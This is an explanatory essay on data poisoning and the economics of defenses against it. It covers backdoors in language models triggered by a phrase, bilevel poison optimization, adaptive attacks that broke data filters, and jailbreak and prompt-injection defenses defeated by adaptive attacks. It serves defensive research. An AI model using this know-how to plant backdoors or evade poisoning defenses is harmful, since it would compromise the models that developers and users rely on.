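# Attacker compute budgets and the value of data poisoning defenses that are costly to break

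## What data poisoning is, and why breaking a defense can cost training runs

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or adds to a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This is possible because developers rarely make all their own data. They scrape the web, download public datasets and pay crowd workers for labels, and anyone who can write to one of those sources can influence the model without access to the developer's computers.

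*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example. A company wants to keep people from seeing a competitor's promotional emails, so it floods them with spam that contains the competitor's name. The recipients' spam filter learns from the mail they get, so it comes to associate the name with spam and puts the competitor's real offers in the junk folder.

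NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim, which is usually one of three. Availability poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy checks will usually catch it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is behavior learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple backdoor for a language model, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair prompts containing the phrase "Current year: 2024" with a stock refusal. The finished model refuses whenever the phrase appears and answers everything else normally, so a developer who never types the phrase has little reason to suspect anything.

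The poison budget is the amount of training data an attacker can alter or add, and it can be tiny. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Access to data is not much of an obstacle to an attack like that. The attacker also has a compute budget, which is the amount of computation available for preparing the poisons. It starts to matter when carelessly made poisons stop working.

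### The attacker's problem as a formula

Researchers usually write the search for good poisons as a bilevel problem, a minimization with another minimization inside it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, give versions for all three aims. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{F}} \; L_{\text{att}}\big(\theta^*(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \,\in\, C \cup P} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

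- $P$ is the set of poisons, the only thing in the formula that the attacker chooses. $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of poison sets open to the attacker: the poison budget limits their size, and often there is also a limit on how far each poison may differ from an ordinary example.
- $C$ is the clean data, and $C \cup P$ is what the victim (whoever trains the model) actually trains on.
- $(x, y)$ is one training example, an input with the output that the model should learn for it.
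- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly a model with those parameters does on that example.
- $\arg\min_\theta$ means "the $\theta$ that makes the following sum smallest". So $\theta^*(P)$ is the model that the victim ends up with after training on the clean data and the poisons together.
- $L_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants.

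Only $L_{\text{att}}$ depends on the attack's aim. For a targeted attack, it is the model's loss on one chosen input, measured against the wrong label the attacker wants. For a backdoor attack, it is the loss on inputs that carry the trigger, measured against the attacker's desired output, plus the loss on ordinary inputs. The second term keeps the model working normally so that nobody gets suspicious. For an attack meant to do general damage, $L_{\text{att}}$ is the negative of the model's loss on clean test data.

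In the outer problem, $P$ appears only inside $\theta^*(P)$. The attacker therefore cannot find out exactly how good a candidate set is without knowing which model it leads to, and for a neural network the only general way to get that model is to train it. So an exact test of one candidate takes one full training run. Swapping a single poison for another changes the inner sum, so strictly speaking the next test takes another run.

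Muhamed and colleagues define an oracle query as training a model on one candidate set of poisons and measuring the result. Choosing 9 poisons from a pool of 900 gives about $10^{21}$ possible sets, while a practical budget may cover only a few hundred queries. But the choice of set can greatly affect the attack's success. In three backdoor settings on LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, they held the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisons fixed and varied only which poisons they used. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, ranged from 3% to 80%.

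The formula leaves out the randomness in neural network training. The starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, and the attacker normally cannot see the victim's random choices. The same poisons can therefore produce different models, and a single trial shows the attacker only one possible result. An attacker who wants poisons that work reliably may need several training runs to test each candidate.

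In practice, attackers can also use less compute. They can approximate the bilevel problem, which avoids most of the retraining, or use poisons that require no search. Cinà and colleagues note in their survey that a fixed trigger, such as a patch pasted onto images, takes little computation because there is nothing to optimize, but that it may work less well and be easier to spot than an optimized perturbation.

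A victim-scale run is a training run as large as the one the defender will do, with the defense switched on. A proxy run is a smaller or shorter run that the attacker uses to predict the result of a victim-scale run. For instance, Muhamed and colleagues fitted a predictor of attack success to small-scale fine-tuning runs, then used it to rank poison sets for full-scale fine-tuning.

### What a defense does to the inner problem

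A training-time defense changes the data processing or the training procedure and aims to make poisons fail. Let $A(C \cup P)$ be the model that ordinary training produces, and let $A_D(C \cup P)$ be the model produced by training on the same data with defense $D$. The attacker needs $L_{\text{att}}(A_D(C \cup P))$ to be low, but trials on an undefended model measure $L_{\text{att}}(A(C \cup P))$. Poisons that minimize the loss on the undefended model may not achieve a low loss on the defended one.

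The main kinds of defense interfere with the inner problem in different places:

- Filtering removes suspicious examples, so that some of the poisons drop out of the sum.
- Robust training changes the training procedure so that a small number of malicious examples has less influence on the result.
- Purification alters the training examples themselves, to destroy whatever an attacker has hidden in them while keeping what the model needs to learn.
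- Partitioning with voting splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and goes with the majority, so that a poison can corrupt only the model whose part it landed in.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, propose a robust training method. At each step, the defender crafts fresh poisons against the current model and trains it to give the right answers anyway. Attackers who prepared their poisons on a normally trained stand-in did very badly, because their perturbations did not fit the model that robust training produced. But Geiping and colleagues add that most changes to training would have the same effect, even a different learning rate. Beating an attacker who did not know about the defense is therefore only weak evidence that the defense is strong.

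The best reply they found was for the attacker to retrain the stand-in with exactly the same defense and settings. They adapted the attacks in their main comparison this way where they could, and the defense still worked well. Gradient matching is an attack that perturbs images so that training on them pushes the model in the direction the attacker wants. Against image classifiers trained from scratch, its average success rate over 20 trials fell from 90% without the defense to 0% with it. However, retraining one stand-in takes roughly as much compute as one victim-scale run, and an attacker with enough compute to retrain hundreds could try many more things.

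### How adaptive attacks broke data cleaning

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it must get past. The classic demonstration for poisoning is *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which examined five common data sanitization defenses, or filters. The first removed points far from the average of their class, and the second measured distance only along the line between the two class averages. The third removed points that a model trained on all the data fitted badly. The fourth removed points outside the main directions of variation in the data, and the fifth removed points far from their nearest neighbors. Between them, these filters defeated every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tested, none of which was designed to evade them.

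Koh and colleagues' new attacks did try to evade the defense. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, with the aim of making the model less accurate overall. The defender then discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker was assumed to know the clean data, the test set and the training procedure. That assumption is generous, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defender should want to withstand even an attacker who knows this much.

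Their attacks place poisons close together, so that each has near neighbors and looks normal to a filter that detects isolated points. The attacker can also write the filter into the optimization as a constraint, which in the notation above means shrinking $\mathcal{F}$ to the poisons that the filter would let through. With the filters in place, the attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on a set of spam and ordinary emails from Enron, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

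One version of the attack applied gradient ascent directly to the bilevel problem and took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on the Enron data. Another reached the same error in 27 seconds. It first picked a bad model for the victim to learn, then solved for poisons that would produce it, which avoided solving the inner problem again at every step. The defense was the same in both cases, and the attacker had found a better method. Any estimate of the compute an attack needs is therefore based on the best attack found so far.

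The attacks targeted linear models, for which training has a well-defined best solution that the attacker can compute. Koh and colleagues leave open whether they would work on neural networks, where poisons that work with one random seed may fail with another. The attacks also did less damage on two image datasets.

In one side experiment, the victim trained with a different optimization method or loss function from the one the attacker had assumed. The attacks still worked against four of the five filters, but the fifth, which discards badly fitted points, now reduced the damage considerably. That filter depends on a trained model, so the attacker has to predict the model correctly to get past it. The more a defense depends on the course of training, the more faithfully the attacker has to reproduce that training, which takes computation.

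Both filtering and the attacks on it have developed since then. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests poisoned language-model data against six data-level defenses, including one setting where the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets. It reports that poisoning can survive data-level defenses.

### When the adaptive attack may simply cost too much

Most of the filters that Koh and colleagues broke took little compute to imitate. Later defenses work throughout training, and their designers have cited the compute an attacker would need as part of the protection. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) presents EPIC, a defense that repeatedly drops examples whose effect on the model looks isolated. To survive it, poisons would have to pull the model in similar directions throughout training, which, according to the paper, makes the attacker's optimization "prohibitive".

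Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, make a similar claim for a defense close to purification. The defense perturbs every training image as much as possible while keeping the model's output nearly unchanged, and adds fresh random noise at every training step. They argue that even with the simplest kind of noise, an attacker would have to account for $2^p$ noise patterns on an image of $p$ pixels.

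That count probably overstates the difficulty. An attacker does not have to try every pattern, only to find poisons that work on average over a sample of them. Liu and colleagues built an adaptive attack that samples patterns this way. It raised the success rate against the defense from about 22% to 31%, a difference within the spread of their results. The original attack had an 83% success rate on an undefended model. So the defense withstood a modest attempt at adaptation, but the experiment does not show how much compute a determined attempt would need.

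Suppose someone finds an adaptive attack that works but takes 300 training runs at the victim's scale. If the victim is fine-tuning a small model at $50 a run (the figures are invented), the attack costs $15,000. If the victim is training a large model from scratch at $50 million a run, the same attack costs $15 billion. Is a defense still useful if a known attack can break it but hardly anyone could afford to carry that attack out?

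## The case for defenses that are expensive to break

People who design safes and fences have long judged a protection by what it costs to defeat. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this idea, called the work factor principle, in a survey of ways to protect information in computers. The principle is to compare the cost of getting past a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. By that standard, a defense that costs $15 billion to break is good against almost every attacker.

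Their example was a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible values. Its strength depends on how fast the attacker can guess. It may be good enough against attackers who have to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that can try a million passwords a second would find it in less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder also had doubts about the work factor, which they listed apart from their eight main design principles as one of two that apply only imperfectly to computers. An attacker can guess passwords by a systematic search of known length. Many other protections cannot be broken by such a search, so attackers wait for a hardware failure or look for a programming mistake, and the time this takes is very hard to estimate.

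To break a training-time defense against poisoning, an attacker may have to test candidate poisons by training on them. The compute needed is then roughly the number of runs times the compute per run, which a defender can calculate. But the attacker may find a shortcut, as Koh and colleagues did with their faster attack on data filters. The case for defenses that take a lot of compute to break therefore depends on shortcuts being rare, or on the attack still needing a lot of compute after someone finds one.

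### When an attack is worth its cost

The work factor principle considers only the attacker's resources, but the attacker's possible gain matters too. Let $c$ be the cost of the cheapest attack the attacker knows of, $B$ the attacker's budget, $p$ the chance that the attack succeeds and $V$ the value of success to the attacker. An attacker who weighs costs against gains will go ahead only if

$$c \le B \quad \text{and} \quad c < pV.$$

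Raising $c$ can therefore deter attackers in two ways. It can push $c$ above the budget $B$, which stops even people who care a great deal about the result, or above the expected gain $pV$, which makes the attack not worthwhile for people who have the budget.

The invented attack needs 300 fine-tuning runs and costs $15,000. An activist with $2,000 cannot afford it, however much the result matters to the cause. A company that wants its competitor's emails in the junk folder may have millions to spend, but if success is worth $40,000 and the chance of success is 25%, the expected gain is $10,000, so the attack loses money. An intelligence agency that values success at $10 million will go ahead. If the attack had cost $500, all three might have tried it.

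Muhamed and colleagues want defenders to base threat models on the attacker's economics, and they give a real figure for part of $c$. Their search for effective poison sets took about 76 GPU-hours for one small benchmark, or about $150 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. At that price, the budget condition excludes almost no attackers, so a defense could raise the price considerably.

*Security Without Detection* (2025) applies similar reasoning to small internet-connected devices. It proposes a defense that makes attackers use computation, time and bandwidth, while the defender pays about half a cent. Even under its least favorable assumptions, the attacker spends over 100 times as much as the defender. According to the paper, that should deter people who value the target at less than $10,000. But at one difficulty setting, its estimates of the attacker's total cost run from $1.10 to $312.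 By the rule above, costs of that size would deter someone seeking a $10,000 prize only if the chance of success were about 3% or less. The paper also excludes states and attackers who need only one attempt.

### How to measure the attacker's extra work

In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) explicitly aim to increase the computing time an attacker needs. Their defense protects a trained image classifier while it is in use, so it does not address poisoning, but the calculation of attack time is a useful model. It defends against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make the classifier mislabel them. The defense first cleans each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in many small steps.

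Let $N$ be the size of the diffusion model and $T$ the number of cleaning steps. The defender's work is roughly proportional to $NT$. An attacker who knows the defense has to work backwards through the steps to find out how each pixel affects the result. With a method that saves memory, this takes work proportional to $NT\log_2 T$. If the cleaning is random, the attacker also has to average over several repetitions, $E$ of them. So the ratio is

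$$\frac{\text{attack time}}{\text{defense time}} \approx \frac{E \cdot NT\log_2 T}{NT} = E\log_2 T.$$

With 100 steps and 20 repetitions, this gives $20 \times 6.64 \approx 133$.

The measured ratios were lower. The simpler version of the defense had a ratio of 72, hardly more than the 71 for DiffPure, an earlier defense of the same type. A version that runs two cleaning processes side by side had a ratio of 103. Attacking it took three times as long as attacking DiffPure, but the defender's cleaning also took twice as long.

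The attacks still worked fairly often. The most damaging one reduced the classifier's accuracy to 53%, compared with 47% for DiffPure, and took about six hours per image instead of one. The extra time might matter to an attacker who needs thousands of images, but hardly to one who needs a single image. *ADBM* (2024) doubts that extra cleaning steps are a good way to slow attackers, because an attack that uses enough compute could cancel the benefit.

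The ratio also compares one attack with one cleaning, but the defender has to clean every image. At a ratio of 103, if fewer than one image in 103 comes from an attacker, the defender uses more computation overall than the attackers do.

For poisoning, the ratio simplifies to about $n$ if the defender trains once and the attacker needs $n$ victim-scale runs. It is 300 for both of the invented attacks at the end of the previous section, although one costs a million times as much as the other. A defender also needs the cost in money to apply the decision rule.

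### Defenses that rely on what the attacker cannot control

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training with More Confidence* that attackers who do not control training can hardly adapt to their defense, NONE. The defense is based on their finding that a backdoor makes some neurons in an image classifier behave almost linearly. After a round of ordinary training, NONE identifies neurons that are active on nearly all inputs, discards training images that produce unusual values in them, resets those neurons and trains again. In the main comparison, NONE reduced the average attack success rate from 93% to 2%. In a separate timing test, it lengthened training by about 9%.

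To get past NONE, an attacker would need a backdoor without the linearity that NONE detects. Wang and colleagues consider this almost impossible for someone who can change only the data, so their adaptive test also let the attacker control the training. The attacker fine-tuned a model so that images with and without the trigger produced similar activity inside it. After the defender applied NONE, the attack still succeeded 68% to 95% of the time, depending on how much weight the attacker gave to that similarity.

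So backdoors that survive NONE exist, and the defender is relying on them being hard to produce through data alone. But attackers who cannot control the victim's training can still simulate it. The code for NONE is public, so they could run it on rented machines and search for poisons that survive. The adaptive test did not cover this. Until someone tries it, adapting may take a lot of compute, but the amount is unknown.

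Papers on more recent defenses make similar arguments, with different assumptions about what the attacker knows. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes an attacker who does not know the model's architecture or training method and cannot query the model during training. *SAGE* (2026) cleans training data by comparing it with examples that the defender has already checked. Attackers who lack the weights of the model that makes the comparison cannot optimize against it directly. Even with the weights, they do not know which examples the defender will check. But the paper leaves adaptive tests to future work and acknowledges that poisons unlike the checked examples could get around both obstacles.

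*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) describes a defense in which the defender swaps parts of models according to a plan found by a computer search. The defender can repeat the search with a new random seed to get a different plan. In a test on a text classifier, an attack designed to beat one plan failed against two others. Preparing for many plans at once would presumably take more compute.

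Saltzer and Schroeder held that a protection should not depend on keeping its design secret, but may depend on keeping secret something specific and easier to guard, such as a key. A random seed chosen after the poisons are in place works much like a key, as does a private list of checked examples. A model's architecture is part of the design, and an attacker may well learn or guess it.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives its adaptive attackers much more knowledge. They know the defense, the architecture and all the clean data, but cannot interfere once the victim has the poisoned dataset. The defense relies on models' tendency to learn poisons faster than ordinary examples, so the attackers made their poisons slower to learn. Their success rate was 99.99% without the defense and 0% with it. This result covers only one attack on one small image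 classifier, but it is better evidence than an untested argument. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) makes similar assumptions in its adaptive tests, and *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a poison filter against an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

### Stopping everyone who cannot train from scratch

Domenic Rosati has made a more general argument about harmful fine-tuning, a related problem in which someone trains a finished model further to remove its safeguards. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), by Rosati and co-authors, defines two standards for a defense. Under strong resistance, no amount of harmful training pushes the model's harmfulness past a limit the defender has set. Weak resistance requires only that passing the limit take more training steps than the attacker's compute budget allows. The framework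 leaves out attackers who can train a large model from scratch. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, a forum post about the same line of research, describes the aim as making such training impossible, hard or expensive for an imagined attacker with a given compute budget.

A reader objected online that Rosati's experiments used tiny attacks and that serious attackers could spend far more. Rosati agreed, and also accepted that these defenses would not affect groups able to train a model from scratch. But Rosati argued that preventing the attack at every budget below that level would still be valuable, and might become more so. If leading models come to cost billions of dollars and regulators can trace training on that scale, a defense that raised the attacker's costs toward that level would leave very few people able to attack without attracting attention.

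Rich groups still have a reason to poison data, because training their own model is no substitute for corrupting someone else's. But if the victim trains from scratch, an attack that needs several training runs as large as the victim's costs more than building a copy of the victim's model. A defense that forces attackers to do that many runs would stop everyone who cannot train a comparable model, along with some groups that can pay for one such run but not several.

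### Fewer attackers, slower attacks or more visible ones

Arguments for defenses that are expensive to break often merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that fewer people can attack, that each attack takes longer, and that attacks become easier to notice.

To show that fewer people can attack, a defender needs to know the price of the best known attack and have some idea of likely attackers' budgets and motives. Raising the price from $150 to $15,000 might exclude most hobbyists, while doubling it to $30,000 might exclude hardly anyone else. The defender also has to show that attackers cannot share the cost. If one group publishes poisons that work on many victims, other attackers can use them almost for free.

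To show that a defense slows attacks, a study should measure how attack success changes as the attacker keeps training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues did this for defenses against harmful fine-tuning in *A Few Steps Further* (2026). They applied six defenses to four models, attacked each defended model at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness at 21 points in each of the 72 runs. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models became almost as harmful as the undefended one. But one defense kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it.

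A defense that slows an attacker down helps if the attacker has a deadline. Someone who must plant poisoned data before a particular web crawl may run out of time, while someone who can wait for next year's model loses little. Changing the defense often may also help. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware and the software that detects it, argues that each new detector makes attackers relearn what gets through. For poisoning, a defender would need to compare how long an adaptive attack takes with how long it will be before the data or the defense changes.

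A defense that forces attackers to use more compute does not necessarily make their attacks easier to notice. *Whetstones* describes malware authors who test their programs on live systems and risk exposure each time. Poisoners can practice on their own computers, where the victim cannot see them, so needing more runs does not by itself give them away. But the poisons that get past a defense may be easier to spot. In tests by Wang and colleagues, NONE cut the attack success rate to 1% when the trigger was 3 by 3 pixels, but the rate was almost 100% when the trigger was 20 by 20 pixels, which covers more than a third of the image. They discount the attack with the larger trigger because they expect administrators to spot it, but they did not test this. A proper test would give the people and tools that normally check training data a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, then compare how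 often they catch poisons that survive the defense with how often they catch ordinary poisons.

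## The case that a high attack cost is not robustness

Several researchers known for breaking defenses reject the idea that a defense is stronger if attacking it takes longer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) imagine two equally robust image classifiers. Finding an adversarial example takes one second for the first and ten seconds for the second. They argue that the extra nine seconds add no robustness, and that it is "not meaningful" to artificially limit an attacker's computing power, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps.

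This makes sense if robustness is a property of the model. Either a small change that fools the classifier exists or it does not, however long the search takes. In the notation for poisoning, a defense $D$ fails if

$$\text{some } P \in \mathcal{F} \text{ gives } L_{\text{att}}\big(A_D(C \cup P)\big) \le t,$$

where $t$ is a loss low enough for the attacker's purposes. Compute does not appear in this condition. The work factor principle adds a separate question, which is whether any likely attacker could afford to find $P$.

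*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing every defense as if it faced an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will take as long as necessary to develop the best attack. Few real attackers are that thorough, but the paper gives this advice because designers have a long record of underestimating attacks, often by trying only weak ones.

### Attacks that were supposed to cost too much

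Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on obscuring gradients, which show an attacker how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's output. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. In two of the six cases, the designers had dismissed a stronger attack partly or wholly because of how much computation it required.

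One of these two defenses resizes each image at random and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. Its designers tested it with an attack on a small set of fixed combinations of size and position, which left the classifier 33% accurate. They called an attack on a much larger set computationally "impossible". There are about 12,500 combinations, but Athalye and colleagues brought accuracy down to zero by using only a random sample of them at each step of the attack. Liu and colleagues' count of $2^p$ noise patterns has the same weakness, because it doesn't rule out an attack that samples the patterns.

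The other defense, PixelDefend, uses an image generator to replace each image with a similar but more typical one before classifying it. Its designers reported 46% accuracy under attack. They had ruled out an attack on the whole system, partly because working backwards through the generator would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues replaced that calculation with a rough approximation and reduced accuracy to 9%.

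The same pattern has since appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but attacks adapted to each defense raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

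The attacks included gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and a competition with over 500 human participants. Against MetaSecAlign, a defense that trains the model to ignore injected instructions, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the genetic algorithm 96%. The attack success rate against Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. The rate was somewhat lower, at 71%, for PIGuard, a filter that looks for injections.

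These results show that the original tests were too weak, but not how much compute the successful attacks used. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of compute because they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defense can rely on computational difficulty if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They object to treating a few days of GPU time, or 24 hours on a cluster, as that kind of difficulty.

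Suppose the cluster has 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, so a day's use costs $48,000. In the earlier example, that cost would stop the activist with $2,000 and the company that expects to gain $10,000, but not the intelligence agency. The defense is broken by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, but by the work factor principle it still protects against two of the three attackers.

### When each trial is a training run

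The comparison between one second and ten is persuasive partly because both attacks are almost free. For a poisoner, the same ratio might mean ten training runs instead of one. At the hypothetical price of $50 a run, the cost rises to $500, which is still small. At $50 million a run, it rises to $500 million, and many attackers who could have paid for one run cannot pay for ten.

Attacks on finished models also use far more trials than most poisoners could afford. GCG, a standard method for finding jailbreaks, optimizes a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. If each query were a training run, the search would cost $12.8 million at $50 a run and $12.8 trillion at $50 million a run. A poisoner therefore cannot directly copy the methods that broke the language model defenses, and needs proxy runs or other shortcuts.

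Randomness is also a bigger obstacle for poisoning attacks than for attacks on a finished network, since each new draw may take another training run. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws at every step to break a defense that randomly switches off parts of such a network.

So the argument applies only partly to poisoning, where a high price per trial can exclude real attackers in a way that a few extra seconds cannot. But the warning about weak tests applies more strongly, because the researchers who evaluate defenses also have to pay for training runs. When Nasr and colleagues doubted a defense, they could attack it thoroughly. If a thorough attack on a poisoning defense takes hundreds of large training runs, perhaps nobody will try one until a rich attacker does, and the defense may have no known breaks only because nobody has tested it properly.

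Evaluators can avoid some of this problem by attacking the same defense on small models, where they can afford hundreds of runs. If the defense fails there, some poisons can survive it, and any protection it gives larger models may come only from the cost of the attack. If it holds, that is useful evidence of robustness, though a larger model may behave differently.

### A weak attack mistaken for a strong network

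Heavy computing requirements have already given poisoning researchers false reassurance once. Before 2017, attacks that solved the bilevel problem with gradients worked only on simple models. The attacker had to calculate how the trained model's parameters would respond to a small change in a poison, and the time this took with the standard method grew with the cube of the number of parameters. For a network with 450,000 parameters, the cube is about $9 \times 10^{16}$. Faster methods existed, but they still required training to reach an almost exact solution, which is impractical for neural networks.

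*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that takes less compute. The attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps, then reverses them one by one to trace how the poison affected the result. The computation time grows with the number of steps, and the attacker does not need to store every intermediate version of the model.

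Muñoz-González and colleagues tried the method on a network of that size, which learned to recognize three handwritten digits from 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisons. The network's error rate barely changed, while the error rate of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, rose from 2% to 4.3% in the same setting. The researchers suggested that deep networks might resist poisoning better than other learning algorithms, but they called the experiments preliminary and asked for a more systematic study.

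Three years later, in *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues poisoned deep networks that the victim trained from scratch. They too traced the effect of poisons through training steps, but only two steps at a time, and they averaged over 24 partly trained networks. They found that poisons made with a single network fitted that network's parameters and failed on new networks. Much of deep networks' apparent resilience had come from the limits of the earlier attack algorithm.

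The comparison is not exact, because the 2017 attack tried to raise the overall error rate, while Huang and colleagues tried to make the network mislabel one chosen image, which may be easier. Still, a defender who judged the danger to neural networks by the best attack of 2017 would have been badly wrong by 2020, and attack costs have kept changing since.

### What limits on computation can and cannot prevent

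Experiments cannot rule out attacks that nobody has invented. A proof might, by showing that finding poisons takes more computation than any real attacker could perform. Cryptographers aim for problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, poisoning attacks can run in polynomial time.

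Their theorem concerns a deterministic training procedure that runs in polynomial time and learns from $m$ examples, each drawn independently from the same distribution. Choose any test input, and let $\mu$ be the chance that a model trained on a fresh, clean dataset gets it wrong. For any higher target $\rho$ below 1, a polynomial-time attacker can raise the chance of that mistake to at least $\rho$. On average, the attacker replaces no more than

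$$b = \frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{m \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

examples, and every replacement has a correct label. A similar result holds for an attacker who wants the model's overall error to exceed some threshold.

With a million training examples, an attacker needs to replace at most about 35,000 of them (3.5%) to raise the chance of a mistake from 10% to 90%. If that chance starts at 1%, the bound is about 346,000, more than a third of the data. If it starts at 0.1%, the bound is larger than the whole dataset, so the defender learns nothing from it.

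The attacker in the proof goes through the training examples in order. At each position, they estimate the chance that the finished model will make the mistake, averaged over random possibilities for the remaining examples. If they find a replacement that would raise this chance by at least a small amount $\tau$, they use it. They also replace the original example if keeping it would lower the chance by $\tau$ or more. Otherwise, they keep the original.

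Each replacement leaves the chance of a mistake about $\tau$ higher, on average, than it would have been. The chance cannot exceed 1, so the attacker makes only about $1/\tau$ replacements. The untouched examples move the chance up and down by small amounts that mostly cancel out. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody choose $\tau$ roughly proportional to $\mu/\sqrt{m}$, which produces the square root in the bound.

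The training procedure in the theorem can include a defense. That makes the result very general, but it has gaps that matter in practice:

- The attacker can replace any example in the dataset. Most real poisoners control only a few sources.
- The mistake must already happen fairly often without an attack. A model trained on clean data will almost never learn to refuse whenever it reads "Current year: 2024", so the theorem gives no useful bound for a backdoor like that. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody leave open how rare the original mistake can be.
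- The attacker can run the victim's exact training procedure. Neural network training is random, so the theorem fits it directly only if the attacker can use the victim's random seed.

A polynomial-time attack can also take far too long to run. The proof gives a running time that grows with $m^{12}$. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, $m^{12}$ is $10^{36}$, and the calculation counts each training run as a single step. That figure is an upper limit, and a better algorithm might need far fewer steps. The theorem shows that the compute an attack needs does not have to grow faster than every polynomial, but it leaves open whether an attack would take 300 training runs or more than anyone could carry out.

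Computational limits can protect a model in some other settings. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct a classification task where an attacker with unlimited compute can fool the classifier by altering test inputs, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot do much damage. They start with any task whose classifier is vulnerable to small changes and attach a digital signature to each input, a short code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match.

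An attacker who alters the input now also has to forge a signature. With unlimited compute, they could try every possible signature until one worked. An attacker with realistic compute might instead replace the key used to check signatures with their own. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode that key so that replacing it would take too many changes.

This does not contradict Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's theorem about altered test inputs, because that theorem requires the parts of an input to be independent of each other, and a signature depends on the rest of the input. Their poisoning theorem requires independence only between training examples, so it would still apply if the parts of each example were linked. Signatures are also a weak defense against poisoning because the attacker may be the author of a web page, and a signature can only show that nobody changed the page after its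 author signed it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational limits can help with practical tasks such as image classification.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that at least one of two statements holds for every classification task learnable with slightly less than $\sqrt{S}$ units of compute: an attacker with about $S$ units can fool every defender with much less than $\sqrt{S}$, or a defender with about $S$ units can withstand every attacker with much less than $\sqrt{S}$. If $S$ is $10^{24}$, its square root is $10^{12}$, so the stronger side has a trillion times as much compute. The result concerns test inputs, and even there it does not settle what happens when an attacker has 300 times the defender's compute.

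Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, attackers cannot use cryptography to plant a backdoor whose triggers only they can recognize. If the model can learn the rule through a training procedure, the defender can use the same procedure to learn it, with no more labeled examples than the attacker used. However, the defender must still obtain those examples, and the proof does not cover poisons whose content the attacker has optimized using a secret key.

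### Why cryptographers can put a number on attack cost

Lengthening Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password to 20 random letters gives about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possibilities. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take over 600 trillion years. Typing 16 more letters multiplies the attacker's work by about $4 \times 10^{22}$. Cryptographic keys work in much the same way. The designer chooses the key length and estimates the work needed to break the key from the best known attack.

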